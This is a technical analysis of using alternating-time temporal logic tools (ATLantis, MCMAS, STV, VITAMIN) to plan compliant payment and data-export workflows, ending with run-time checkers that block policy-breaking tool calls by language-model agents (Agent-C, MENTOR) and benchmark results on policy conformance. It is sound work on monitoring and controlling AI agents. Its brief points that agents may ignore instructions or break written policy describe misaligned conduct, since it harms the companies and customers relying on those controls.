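Léveillé calls a strategy "uniform" if it is the only one that achieves the goal. In the standard sense, a strategy is uniform if it doesn't depend on facts the agent can't observe. The two properties are largely unrelated, since a goal may have many strategies that are uniform in the standard sense, or a single strategy that isn't.

The difference matters because ATLantis can skip the search for uniform strategies to save time. Léveillé skipped it for Goldseeker, arguing that uniform strategies are unlikely when agents can move freely. For example, two agents at the treasure could mine immediately or bump into a wall before mining. This is a reason to expect several strategies, but it doesn't show that any of them works for an agent with limited knowledge.

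Without this search, MCMAS may return a strategy that relies on hidden facts. Its default setting assumes that players can observe everything, according to its manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) warn in *MCMAS* that strategies can involve guessing if they are not required to be uniform.

The export agent runs this risk whenever a new file may or may not contain personal data. ATLantis makes one plan for both cases. If it skips uniform strategies, that plan may start with "send" or "redact" instead of the scan Bot needs first.

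For a payment, a guess could mean paying twice. Suppose the connection to the bank fails during a transfer, and Bot doesn't know whether the invoice is still open or already paid. The strategy for an open invoice is to pay, and the strategy for a paid invoice is to do nothing. If ATLantis stores the strategy to pay for both cases, Bot may send the money again.

Having ATLantis search for uniform strategies is not a sufficient precaution by itself. The tool represents uncertainty by giving MCMAS several starting states, but in MCMAS, what an agent can tell apart depends on the variables it can observe. If Bot can observe the variable that holds the file's content, MCMAS lets it choose a different action for each kind of file, however many starting states there are. The modeller must hide the content from Bot and record the scan result in a separate, visible variable.

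Goldseeker would have had the opposite problem. The part of its ISPL file that the paper prints keeps all four coordinates in the environment's private variables, and BA's definition doesn't list any of them as visible, so BA would see only whether it had already mined. A uniform strategy would have to give BA the same action at every position until it mined, so BA could not walk to the treasure and then mine it. If the coordinates are also hidden in the complete file, the search would fail from almost every start because BA can't see them, not because the agents can move freely.

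If MCMAS finds no uniform strategy, ATLantis requests an ordinary one and adds it to the same list of plans. An export agent without a scanner would therefore still receive a plan for files of unknown content, but that plan would be a guess. For compliance work, the company should change this step so that ATLantis reports that the search failed and the agent hands the case to a person.

Searching for uniform strategies can take a lot of computation, because there may be very many candidates and MCMAS tests them one at a time, as Lomuscio and Raimondi describe. ATLantis would have to do this search in every run of MCMAS. But a company can't execute a plan that depends on facts its agent can't see. *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies* uses the term "executable strategies" and identifies an experimental version of MCMAS as the only tool at the time that could verify whether one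 exists.

### Plans made for one possible case

Sometimes even an ordinary strategy doesn't exist, because the goal can't be reached from at least one of the possible starting states. ATLantis then assigns specific values to the unknown variables and looks for a plan it has already computed for those values. If it finds one, it uses that plan for the whole range of possible starting states. Léveillé concludes that the goal is unachievable only if this fails for every combination of values.

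Suppose Bot's goal is to pay an invoice with verified bank details and a granted approval:

⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩ F (paid ∧ verified ∧ granted)

The bank details are verified, but the approval system is down, so Bot doesn't know whether the manager granted or refused approval. Bot can pay if the manager granted it, but can't reach the goal if the manager refused. MCMAS therefore finds no single strategy that works in both cases, and ATLantis reuses the plan for a granted approval. Bot then pays an invoice that the manager may have refused. In an export workflow, the same step would make the agent send a customer's file without knowing whether she consented.

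This fallback is reasonable in a treasure hunt, where acting on a hopeful assumption may waste only a few moves, but a company often can't reverse a payment or recall exported data. In this example, letting Bot hold invoices after a refusal avoids the fallback because Bot can then finish in both cases. But the ordinary search may still return a guess, so the company needs to remove both steps.

### New plans after every observation

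BDI agents normally follow a plan until they complete it. ATLantis plans start with a command that drops all earlier intentions, so a new plan replaces the old one whenever the agent's beliefs change. The agent needs this because an AgentSpeak plan is a fixed sequence of actions. A plan such as "check, request, pay" has no branch for a mismatch or a refusal, so it is safe only if Bot selects a new plan after each answer. Bot may therefore never get past the first action of any plan.

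In the fourth round of the Goldseeker example, RA's new plan began with a move right into a wall, so RA stayed where it was. Léveillé explains that MCMAS had many strategies to choose from, and that this one was still meant to lead RA to the treasure. That may be true if RA follows the whole plan. But if its beliefs change after the first move, RA drops the rest, and the next plan may also start with a wasted move. One plan could even move RA left and the next move it right again.

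For a payment agent, "wait" is the equivalent of walking into a wall. Suppose the model includes a visible fact that changes every few minutes, such as whether the exchange rate is above a limit. Each change triggers a new plan, and if each new plan starts with "wait", an approved invoice may remain unpaid long after its due date. A plan computed by working backward from the goal avoids this problem because each action reduces the number of steps still needed, but ATLantis doesn't record that number.

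Switching plans is less of a problem for prohibitions. If every plan Bot uses complies with the rule in all the cases its guard allows, so does each plan's first action. Switching can delay a payment, but it can't by itself cause a forbidden one. This holds only if the company has removed guesses and fallbacks and Bot is the only agent named in the formula's brackets.

Replacing plans creates another risk when there are two agents in the brackets. ATLantis computes BA's and RA's plans separately, so the plans may belong to different joint strategies. If both agents are at the treasure, BA's plan may be to mine immediately while RA's is to bump into the wall first. BA would use up its only attempt, and they could no longer get the treasure. Léveillé points out that cooperating agents must agree on a goal, which they can do by communicating, and also on a strategy. Two payment agents that must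 release a transfer in the same step could likewise act at different times.

An older logic could help find such faults before release. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, extended ATL so that a formula can restrict some agents to a given set of plans and goals. A developer can then check whether a team that is physically able to do a task can still do it using only its plans. Each plan in this logic contains a single action, which is also how the Goldseeker agents used their plans. In a workflow without hidden facts, such a check could in principle reveal a set of plans that lets Bot wait forever.

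### Can more than one agent be uncertain?

Léveillé writes that MCMAS lets the user specify uncertainty for only one agent and assumes that all the others know everything. The documentation doesn't support this. According to *MCMAS v1.2.2*, each agent can have its own list of visible environment variables, under `Lobsvars`. Lomuscio and colleagues give an example with two agents, each of which sees a variable that the other can't. Two export agents with different information could start like this:

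```
Agent Scanner
  Lobsvars = {scan_result};
  ...
Agent Sender
  Lobsvars = {contract};
  ...
```

The MCMAS option `-uniform` requires uniform strategies from all agents, and `-ufgroup` limits the requirement to a named group. The restriction to one uncertain agent therefore comes from ATLantis, which requires the user to select a single agent and varies only the starting states. The manual and the article describe MCMAS 1.2.2, and version 1.3.0 has since become available.

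Léveillé also defends the assumption that the other agents know everything. The alternative he considers, a plan that depends on knowing what every other agent knows, would work only if they all shared their uncertainty, which competitors have no reason to do. The assumption does no harm for players outside the brackets, because an ATL plan must work against anything they might do, but it is too optimistic for partners inside them. A joint plan may have Sender choose the redacted version of a file exactly when the file contains personal data, even though only Scanner has seen the result.

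A related complaint is that MCMAS returns only one of many possible strategies and ATLantis can't influence which one, but the MCMAS manual lists options that give ATLantis some influence. With `-f 1`, MCMAS generates all strategies for the outermost ATL operator, so ATLantis could compare them and keep the shortest. With `-w`, MCMAS gives priority to states it hasn't visited, which should make a payment plan less likely to start with "wait" when waiting changes nothing. This option might not have prevented RA's move into the wall, because if BA moved in the same step, the overall state was new even though RA stayed where it was.

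Léveillé plans to replace MCMAS because of these two limitations, and expects he may have to write a new model checker. Given the options in the manual, changing ATLantis first would probably be easier.

### Other limits the author names

ATLantis depends on a correct ISPL file, and Léveillé warns that small mistakes in it can produce plans that violate the intended behavior. He says a correct file avoids this problem but can't include unknown properties of the environment.

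He also says that the plans may not work in nondeterministic environments, because a game model allows only one next state for each combination of actions. He considers this a limitation of ATL as a whole. This is too pessimistic for uncertain answers, since another player can supply them, as the registry does in the payment model. New facts and actions are harder to handle. If the company gives Bot another tool or adds a step to its approval process, it has to update the model and recompute all the plans.

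According to the paper, the algorithm takes exponential time and has been used only on Goldseeker. Léveillé intends to measure its performance on several more complex systems.

He presents the use of ATL to generate BDI plans as new, and it may well be. In claiming more broadly that ATL appears to be unexplored in multi-agent planning, he overlooks van der Hoek and Wooldridge's work from 2002 and Jamroga's planning algorithm from 2004.

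### Use in payments and exports

There seems to be no published example of a company using ATL to compute plans for payments or exports of personal data, but this is based only on a brief search of research papers on payments and workflows. The search didn't cover data exports or news reports, and companies may use such methods without publishing anything.

Two 2026 papers present related research. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* concerns business processes that involve agents, and cites work on synthesis from linear temporal logic. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* deals with computing strategies from logics in the same family as ATL. Neither describes a payment or export system in use, so a company that wants to try ATLantis has only the Goldseeker results as evidence and would have to test the tool on its own workflow.

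## Choosing a solver and how large a workflow it can handle

No single solver suits every question about an invoice workflow. An ATL model checker can determine whether Bot can follow the payment rules whatever the approver and the bank registry do. If the company only wants to know which employees may enter, approve and release an invoice, a much simpler solver is enough.

| Question | Kind of solver | Input | Output | What a positive answer guarantees |
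|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can these players bring about, whatever the others do? | ATL model checker | game model, ATL formula | true or false, often a strategy | The players can reach the goal against any behavior of the others. |
| What should one agent do, whatever happens around it? | synthesis from linear temporal logic on finite runs | one formula, with variables split between agent and environment | a controller, or "impossible" | Every run ends and satisfies the formula. |
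| What should one agent do if its actions can turn out differently? | planner for uncertain outcomes | actions with their possible results, a goal | a branching plan | The plan reaches the goal whichever results occur. |
| Who may do which step? | workflow-satisfiability solver | steps, permissions, constraints | a person for each step | The assignment breaks no constraint. |
| How likely is success? | probabilistic model checker | model with probabilities, a threshold | true or false | Success is at least as likely as the threshold. |
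| Can the players meet a deadline? | timed model checker | model with clocks, a timed formula | true or false, sometimes deadline values | This depends on the logic, as some tools show only that a punctual run exists. |

### Several independent players

MCMAS is the natural first choice for the payment model because the model is already written in MCMAS's input language and Bot can observe its full state. MCMAS is also fast on small models. In the Goldseeker test, it completed thousands of runs in about five minutes.

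STV, the Strategic Verifier, looks for strategies that use only what each player can see. In *PSTV*, Kamiński, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2026) tested its newest branch on a model of an electronic voting system with 1,717,232 states. The tool took 103 seconds to build the model and another 80 to find that a formula without probabilities was false. It stores every state separately, and the test server had 991 GB of memory. This branch doesn't support formulas with one coalition bracket inside another, so it can't check the earlier formula for cases that the finance department can reopen.

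VITAMIN supports a family of logics, including the one for natural strategies. It runs in a web browser, and *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) presents it as a tool for both experts and non-experts.

ATL\*AS handles the richer logic ATL\*. It reads a subset of ISPL with an added list of final states, so the payment file would need few changes. Its algorithms return the set of states where the formula is true, and a company would have to add a step that saves the successful actions as a plan. *ATL\*AS* reports these results from a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory:

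| Test | Solver | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter, finite runs | ATL\*AS, listing each state | nearly 500,000 | over 27 hours |
| Counter, finite runs | ATL\*AS, symbolic | over 3 million | under 1.5 hours |
| Cyberattack, finite runs | ATL\*AS, symbolic | over 1 million | under 1 hour |
| Fair scheduler, infinite runs | ATL\*AS, symbolic | 257 | 21 seconds |
| Fair scheduler, infinite runs | MCMAS-SL[1G] | 257 | about 17 hours |

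In the counter test, the players try to raise a counter to its maximum within a limited number of steps. In the scheduler test, processes compete for a resource, and each one that waits must eventually stop waiting. MCMAS-SL[1G] extends MCMAS to a fragment of strategy logic, so its 17-hour run time doesn't show how fast plain MCMAS checks an ATL formula. MCMAS-SL[1G] was faster than ATL\*AS with only two processes.

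Long formulas can stop ATL\*AS even when the model is small. In one test, the model had about 1,000 states and the formula listed values that a counter must reach. Running time grew steadily up to 11 values and exponentially from 12. At 19, all three programs that translate formulas into automata ran out of resources. A company with a long sequence of required milestones should therefore record progress as a fact in the model to keep the formula short.

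The finite-run definition considers only runs that reach a final state, which can give misleading results for payment workflows. If the closed cases are the final states and Bot waits forever, no run reaches a final state, so no run can violate the formula. "Bot can guarantee a correct payment" then counts as true even though the approver may refuse. The counter and cyberattack models avoid this with a step limit. The payment model needs one too, with every state at the limit marked as final, so that an invoice still open then counts as a failure.

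The cyberattack scenario has five servers, one attacker and two automated defenders with a shared budget. The researchers found that the defenders need at least 10, 12 or 14 units to guarantee a clean result after ten steps, depending on how the defenders turn warning signs into suspicion.

The scenario's formula requires only that the server is clean when the run ends, so a breach that the defenders repair in time counts as a success. Exported personal data cannot be recalled, so an export rule adapted from this scenario needs "always", which requires compliance throughout the run. The scenario also only approximates hidden information. Each defender's level of suspicion limits which responses it may use, but the strategy that chooses among them may still depend on the whole state. When two servers look equally suspicious, for example, the strategy can still have a defender inspect the one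 the attacker is on. Real defenders would not know which one that is, so they might need a larger budget.

### Questions that do not need ATL

Synthesis from linear temporal logic on finite runs treats everyone except Bot as one environment. It needs no separate game model, but the formula must describe both what Bot should achieve and how the workflow behaves, such as that the registry answers every check. The company can, however, combine several temporal goals in one formula, which plain ATL does not allow.

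The solver produces a controller that chooses the agent's next action from the inputs so far and stops when the task is complete. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. A Mealy controller sees the current input before it acts, while a Moore controller sees only earlier inputs. If the customer withdraws consent in the same step in which her file would be sent, a Mealy controller can still hold the file back. A Moore controller would see the withdrawal too late, so it can keep the rule only by never sending anything. The Mealy version is realistic only if the company's software checks consent and sends the file as one indivisible operation.

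When a single agent acts against its environment, the problem stays decidable even if some information is hidden, whereas in ATL hidden information can make it undecidable. Alon and colleagues note that the single-agent problem has the same worst-case complexity class with and without hidden inputs. In one of their examples, the controller finishes in one step if it sees both inputs and needs two if one is hidden. They built their tool on ltlfsynt, the top-ranked solver for finite runs in the 2025 synthesis competition.

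These solvers can also perform much better by splitting a rulebook into separate rules. In *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested their tool Cosy on 3,380 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. It solved 3,149, while the best of four other tools solved 3,000. Cosy solved 1,590 of the 1,689 problems that consisted of several formulas joined by "and". In 1,031 cases it never had to combine the formulas, because one was impossible to guarantee even alone.

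A company can also use such a result to identify the rule to reconsider. But 3,200 of the 3,380 problems were random formulas, so the success rate may differ for real compliance rules.

If the agent cannot guarantee all its rules, a solver can look for the best result the agent can guarantee. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) tests this on 1,145 problems in which the rules, 2 to 50 per problem, cannot all be guaranteed. This approach is useful for preferences, such as paying early enough to get a discount. The company should keep legal prohibitions out of the trade-off, or the solver may drop a consent requirement to meet a deadline.

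Planners for uncertain outcomes take a list of actions and their possible results, which is often easier to write than a formula. Some also allow plans that retry, which helps when a registry sometimes returns "unavailable". A *strong cyclic* plan queries the registry again after each failure and succeeds as long as the registry doesn't fail forever. Assuming that the registry will recover is reasonable during a short outage but not if the service has shut down.

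Workflow-satisfiability solvers deal only with people and steps. Suppose three different people must enter, approve and release each invoice. Ana or Carla may enter it, Ana or Ben may approve it, and only Ben may release it. The only valid assignment is Carla, Ana, Ben. If Ana enters the invoice, nobody can finish it, because Ben would have to both approve and release it. The solver can warn the company before Ana starts, and can also show that no invoice can be completed while Carla is on holiday. In the worst case, the number of assignments is the number of people raised to the power of the number of steps. With 50 people and 5 steps, that is 312.5 million, but permissions usually rule out most of them. The solver doesn't predict what Ana will decide, so the company still needs a game model for refusals.

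All these methods require a process that the company has already designed. MsATL needs only the formula and searches for a model that satisfies it. Kacprzak, Niewiadomski and Penczek (2020), in *SAT-Based ATL Satisfiability Checking*, use MCMAS and STV to test partial models during the search. The resulting model can suggest a new approval process, but it may give the approver or the bank powers they don't actually have. The user can restrict the search, for example by fixing the number of players and their states.

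### Letting a language model propose the plan

Checkers for natural strategies usually try every list of rules up to a limit on the number of symbols in the rules' conditions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* gives a bound on the number of lists. With five propositions, three logical connectives and four actions, the bound is about 8.6 billion for a limit of 3 symbols and about 7 × 10¹⁶ for a limit of 4, ignoring constant factors.

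The study replaces this search with guesses from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Given the game model, the coalition, the goal and the size limit, it proposes an ordered list of rules for each coalition member. A program first rejects answers with unknown actions or a missing default rule, and VITAMIN then checks the rest. If a proposal fails although an ordinary ATL strategy exists, the language model receives an explanation and tries again.

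An accepted strategy is sound because VITAMIN checks it without relying on the language model. VITAMIN removes every coalition move that the proposed rules do not prescribe, leaves the other players' moves unrestricted, and tests whether every remaining run meets the goal. A correct strategy passes whether it was guessed or computed.

The researchers built a dataset of 4,211 instances, each with a game model and a formula, and report results for 1,411 of them. In 41 cases, the language model proposed a strategy that VITAMIN rejected (a "false positive"). In 72 cases, it proposed no valid strategy although an ATL strategy existed. The other 1,298 outcomes were correct, for a reported accuracy of 92%.

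The 92% figure includes cases where the system correctly proposed nothing, so it isn't the share of solvable workflows for which the system finds a plan. It also leaves out 51 instances in which the answer was cut off at the token limit. If these are additional to the 1,411 and count as failures, the accuracy is about 89%. However, some of the 72 misses may have been correct, because the ATL check shows only that some strategy exists, and that strategy may need more rules than the size limit allows.

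A missing proposal is weak evidence that no plan exists, unless the ATL check also finds no plan. Natural strategies are a subset of ATL strategies, so if the check finds no ATL strategy, no natural strategy exists either.

The study compares its running times with those of *NatSTV* (2025), a tool that searches natural strategies exhaustively:

| Tool | States | Players in coalition | Size limit | Time |
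|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 s |
| Qwen3-32B and VITAMIN | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 s |
| NatSTV | 10 | 3 | 8 | 96 s |
| Qwen3-32B and VITAMIN | 10 | 2 | 5 | 80 s |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | timed out |
| Qwen3-32B and VITAMIN | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 s |
| Qwen3-32B and VITAMIN | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 s |

The two tools never ran with the same settings. At 10 states, NatSTV had a larger coalition and a higher size limit than the language model, which enlarged its search. A high limit such as 100 makes the task easier for a language model because it allows longer answers. NatSTV's exhaustive search, if it finishes, can also prove that no strategy exists within the limit, which a language model's answer can't do. The comparison includes only times, not how often the language model found a strategy at 50 states.

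The payment model has 33 states, so it would fit within the tested range. In the export model, the rule "if the file is personal, redact it" could pass the check even though Bot cannot see the file's content before a scan, because the conditions in a natural strategy can use any proposition in the model. The company would have to either reject rules whose conditions depend on hidden facts before VITAMIN checks them, or use the version of the model in which the scanner is a player.

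### How company workflows grow

Real workflows quickly exceed these sizes. Twenty facts with three values each have 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A single invoice may need few facts, but a company handles many invoices at once. Ten payments with 15 open states each have 15¹⁰ joint states, or about 5.8 × 10¹¹. Kamiński and colleagues saw similar growth in a simple voting model, where each added voter multiplied the number of states by about eight, up to 66,855 with five voters. With six, the tool could not build the model within three hours.

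One remedy is to compute a plan for a single invoice and reuse it for all of them, which works as long as every rule concerns one invoice at a time. If the company may pay out no more than 50,000 euros a day, ten invoices of 8,000 euros paid on the same day will break the limit even if each follows a correct plan. Reusing the plan also fails when suppliers split invoices. If invoices above 10,000 euros need two approvals, a supplier can send two invoices for 9,000 euros instead of one for 18,000, and a plan that covers only one invoice can't detect the split.

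Checking the daily limit directly requires a model that contains all ten payments and the running total. The total can take 51 values if it is recorded in thousands of euros, which brings the number of states to about 2.9 × 10¹³.

Abstraction reduces the number of combinations most when many facts are irrelevant to the rule. If only eight of the twenty facts affect it, 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations remain. Invoices that follow the same rules are also interchangeable, so the model can store how many invoices are in each state instead of which ones. Ten payments then have 1,961,256 joint states instead of 5.8 × 10¹¹. The reduction is smaller when the invoices differ. With two classes of amount, each payment has 30 open states, and the count rises to about 636 million.

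Symbolic methods did well in the counter test, but even there the running time grew roughly with the square of the number of states. At that rate, solving a model with 3.5 billion states would take more than two centuries. A real workflow may take much less time, because it may reach only a few of the combinations, or much more, if its states are less regular. A company can find out only by running the solver on models of increasing size.

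Decomposition works for the daily limit if the company adds a service, called the ledger, that keeps the day's total. Before each payment, Bot sends the ledger a request to reserve the amount, and the ledger approves it only if the total stays within 50,000 euros. In the model of a single invoice, the ledger is another player that may approve or refuse the request. The reservation status has four values (none, pending, reserved and refused), so the model has at most 33 × 4 = 132 states, however many invoices the company handles.

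The company then checks two smaller claims: Bot never pays without a reservation for the same amount, and the ledger never reserves more than the limit. Together they imply that the day's payments stay within the limit. The ledger must process requests one at a time, or two agents could both reserve the last 8,000 euros.

The same service can catch split payments by keeping a total for each supplier and requiring a second approval once that total passes 10,000 euros. Bot can then no longer guarantee payment of every approved invoice, because the ledger may reject a payment. The rules must therefore allow Bot to hold a rejected invoice or try again the next day.

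Another way to represent a total is to give each action a cost. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) adds action costs to VITAMIN and gives each agent a budget that never refills. A model of one day could then limit Bot's payments without a separate fact for the total. But the cost of an action cannot depend on the state, so "pay 5,000" and "pay 8,000" would have to be different actions. Because each agent has its own budget, two payment agents could still exceed the company's limit unless their budgets add up to no more than 50,000 euros.

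### Error rates and deadlines

Suppose the export agent's scanner misses 2% of the files that contain personal data but never raises a false alarm. The ordinary ATL formula for sending every file in the right form is then false, as it would be if the scanner missed only one such file in a million. The yes-or-no result is the same for both scanners, although the difference between them matters to the company.

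Probabilistic ATL adds a threshold to the coalition bracket:

⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩≥0.98 F (sent ∧ (personal ↔ redacted))

This means that Bot can send a file in the right form with at least 98% probability. The claim is true if Bot scans each file once and follows the result. It is false with a 99% threshold, because the scan has only a 98% chance of recognizing a personal file.

The threshold applies to one file, and the risk is higher when Bot sends many. If the scanner misses 2% of personal files and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 personal files leaves unredacted is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. To keep that chance below 1%, the scanner can miss only about one personal file in 10,000. Scanning each file twice would reduce the miss rate to 0.04% if the two scans failed independently, but the same scanner will probably miss the same data again.

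The company can keep "Never send an unredacted file unless the scanner reported it clean" as an ordinary ATL rule, without a probability, because it concerns only Bot's behavior and Bot can guarantee it. The company can state the scanner's error rate separately. The claim that no personal data leaves the company needs a probability because it also depends on the scanner.

The 2% figure is also valid only if the scanner's misses happen by chance. An employee smuggling out customer records could hide them in an image that the scanner always misses. For that threat, the scanner's answer should still be modeled as another player's choice, and the company needs a different safeguard.

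According to Kamiński and colleagues, PRISM and Storm check probabilistic properties, and PRISM-games also handles strategies when players can see everything. Their tool, PSTV, is the first they know of for probabilistic ATL with hidden information. In one test, a voter chooses candidate 2 with probability 0.7, and a coercer leaves her unpunished with probability 0.7. The ATL formula "she can ensure both" is false, but the version with a 40% threshold is true because the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

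Probabilistic answers take longer to compute. On the five-voter model with 66,855 states, PSTV took 82 seconds to check the ATL formula and 528 seconds to check the probabilistic one. On the model with 1.7 million states, the probabilistic check did not finish within three hours. It makes sense to check the prohibitions first and use probabilities only in a smaller model of the scanning step.

Deadlines often don't need a timed tool. If a supplier gives a discount for payment within ten days, the modeller can add a day counter, which multiplies the number of states by at most about eleven. Timed tools help when exact durations matter or when the company wants the solver to choose the deadline.

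In *SMT4STECTL*, Niewiadomski, Przychodzki and colleagues (2026) present a tool that fills in missing transitions and time limits. They tested it on surveillance missions with two to five drones, which must reach a target, watch it and return before their fuel runs out. For two drones, the tool found a deadline of 1, an observation time of 3 and a fuel limit of 5 time units.

This answer is weaker than an ATL guarantee because, inside the coalition bracket, the logic requires only that at least one run meets the deadline. For an invoice, that could mean that Bot pays on time if the approver happens to answer quickly. If the tool finds no model, it has ruled out only models within its search bounds. Niewiadomski and colleagues list Maude as a tool that checks the full timed logic, which can also express requirements on every run.

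Some service agreements need both the probabilistic and the timed extension, such as "the customer gets her data within three days in 95% of cases". Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues are working on a logic that combines strategies, probability and time in *Towards Probabilistic Strategic Timed CTL* (2026). For a workflow measured in whole days, a company can already approximate such a rule by adding a day counter to a probabilistic model.

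## Running the plan with a language-model agent

A computed plan gives an action for each state of the workflow, but a program still has to carry it out. A company can divide this work between ordinary software and a language model in two ways. In the *engine design*, a workflow engine tracks each case and starts its next step according to the computed plan, and the language model only reads documents and fills in fields. In the *checker design*, the language model chooses every step, and a program between the model and its tools blocks calls that would break a rule.

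### The case for each design

When an invoice arrives in the engine design, the language model extracts the supplier's name, the account number and the amount. The engine records the case as unchecked, unapproved and open, finds that state in the plan, and sends the account number to the bank registry. After each answer, the engine looks up the new state. The language model may also draft the message to the approver or translate a free-text reply into "granted" or "refused", but it has no access to the payment tool.

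The best argument for this design is that the solver's guarantee carries over to the running system. The engine takes every action from the table, so it can't skip the approval. It closes each invoice within five steps as long as the registry and the approver respond. The language model can't change the order of steps even if it ignores its instructions, so the company can switch to a newer model without retesting that order. The guarantee also holds if a language model proposed the plan, provided a model checker accepted it.

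The checker design is most useful when tasks vary too much to model. In a single conversation, a customer may return a camera, correct an address on another order and drop a third request halfway through. A game model of all such conversations would be enormous, but only a few rules matter, such as confirming the customer's identity first and refunding to the original payment method. The company writes down only those rules and leaves the rest to the language model, which can also look for another approach when one fails.

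Invoices mostly follow the same few steps, so the engine design suits them better. A company that prefers the checker design for invoices should know what its checker tests in each call.

### The two-signature dead end

Suppose a payment of 20,000 euros needs signatures from two different people, the second of whom must be the director. Ana, the finance manager, can also sign. A checker tests each signature request against these two conditions and allows the payment once both signatures exist.

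The agent asks the director first. Both conditions concern the second signature, so the checker allows the request, and the director signs. Now nobody can sign second. Ana can't because she isn't the director, and the director can't because the signatures must come from different people. The checker blocks both requests and the payment. If the company lets the agent hold an invoice only after a refusal, the agent can't hold this one either. The log contains no violation, but the case is stuck until someone cancels the director's signature.

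A solver that works backward from correctly closed cases avoids this:

| Round | Situation | Why it enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | paid with both signatures, or held after a refusal | The case has closed correctly. |
| 1 | both have signed, or someone has refused | Bot can pay or hold. |
| 2 | Ana has signed and the director has the request | Both answers lead to round 1. |
| 3 | Ana has signed | Bot can ask the director. |
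| 4 | Ana has the first request | A refusal leads to round 1, a signature to round 3. |
| 5 | nobody has signed | Bot can ask Ana. |
| never | the director has the first request, or has signed first | A signature from the director leads to the dead end. |

Under the plan, the agent therefore asks Ana first. A company could get the same result by adding a rule that the director never signs first, but only after somebody has noticed the problem. The solver finds this order from the two original conditions and the goal of closing the case.

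### Checkers that look ahead

A checker can ask more than whether a call breaks a rule now. Its decision about asking the director first depends on the question:

| Question | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does this call break a rule now? | no | allow |
| Can the agent still avoid every forbidden step? | yes, by never paying | allow |
| Can the case still close correctly in some way? | yes, if the director refuses | allow |
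| Can the agent close it correctly whatever the signers answer? | no | block |

Agent-C, the tool Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, addresses the second or third question, depending on the rules it receives. It keeps a record of every tool call with its arguments, its result and the relevant data at the time. When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation would satisfy all the rules. If none would, Agent-C discards the call and the language model tries again.

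"Any continuation" includes those that depend on other people giving convenient answers. In ATL terms, the coalition in the third question includes every player, while in the fourth it includes only the agent. If the rules require the agent to close the case, Agent-C's test still allows the agent to ask the director first, since the director might refuse. Once the director has signed, the solver correctly reports that no continuation works, but it is then too late for the agent to comply.

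Agent-C also limits the number of retries and sends the language model an error message when they run out. If the language model stops while a required step is still missing, the run ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove compliance for runs that end normally, but they don't prove that every run ends normally.

MENTOR, which Anand and colleagues published in October 2026, comes closer to answering the fourth question. Before any task begins, it marks calls as *unsafe* or *progressing* by analyzing a game in which the environment determines the results of the agent's calls. A call is unsafe if it breaks a requirement immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable, and progressing if it advances an open duty. While the agent works, MENTOR blocks unsafe calls and suggests progressing ones. If the translated rules include the duty to close the case, MENTOR should mark "ask the director"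 as unsafe at the start.

These marks correspond to parts of the backward calculation. An unsafe call takes the agent out of the set of states from which it can still succeed, while a progressing call should bring it closer to the end. If MENTOR blocked only unsafe calls, the agent could wait forever. So when an allowed call leaves a duty open, MENTOR adds a reminder to the result and does not let the agent declare the task finished, up to a preset number of calls. The agent can still ignore the reminders until it reaches that limit, whereas an engine always takes a step toward the end.

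### Is run-time evaluation the general case?

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that evaluating each step at run time is the general form of control over agents. They write a rule as a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P the steps it has taken so far, s\* the step it proposes, and Σ the facts shared by all of the company's agents, such as which agent has read which data. The result is the probability that the proposed step breaks the rule.

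Access control is then a special case in which the decision depends only on the agent and the type of step. It can remove the payment tool from an agent, but it can't refuse a payment at one time and allow the same payment later. Instructions in the prompt aren't a special case, because they make a forbidden step less likely without evaluating it. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that a company can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps only at run time.

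This is convincing for an agent that chooses its own steps. The engine design also fits the framework, because looking up the current state in a table is a run-time evaluation, and the state summarizes the steps so far. Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to need only a few stored values, such as whether an approval has occurred. The shared facts Σ are useful for limits that involve several agents, such as a cap on the company's daily payments.

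Even if a framework can express every rule, a company still has to choose which function to use. To prevent the dead end, the function must return 1 when the agent proposes to ask the director first. It can do so only if someone has added a special rule or a solver has worked out which states still allow the case to close. Kaptein and colleagues list looking several steps ahead as a promising direction but haven't developed it.

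Run-time evaluation alone therefore can't guarantee completion. The paper's stated objective is to complete as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations within a budget, and it acknowledges that a checker could meet the budget by blocking everything. The argument is conceptual and has no experiments. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops a run-time policy engine.

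### What the tests found

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has to follow a written company policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the team ran each experiment three times. In the table, "success" counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance alone | With Agent-C | Success alone | With Agent-C |
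|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

In the paper's main results, Agent-C raised overall conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The starting figures are low partly because they include 34 extra tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. On the 165 ordinary tasks, both models conformed about 86% of the time without Agent-C.

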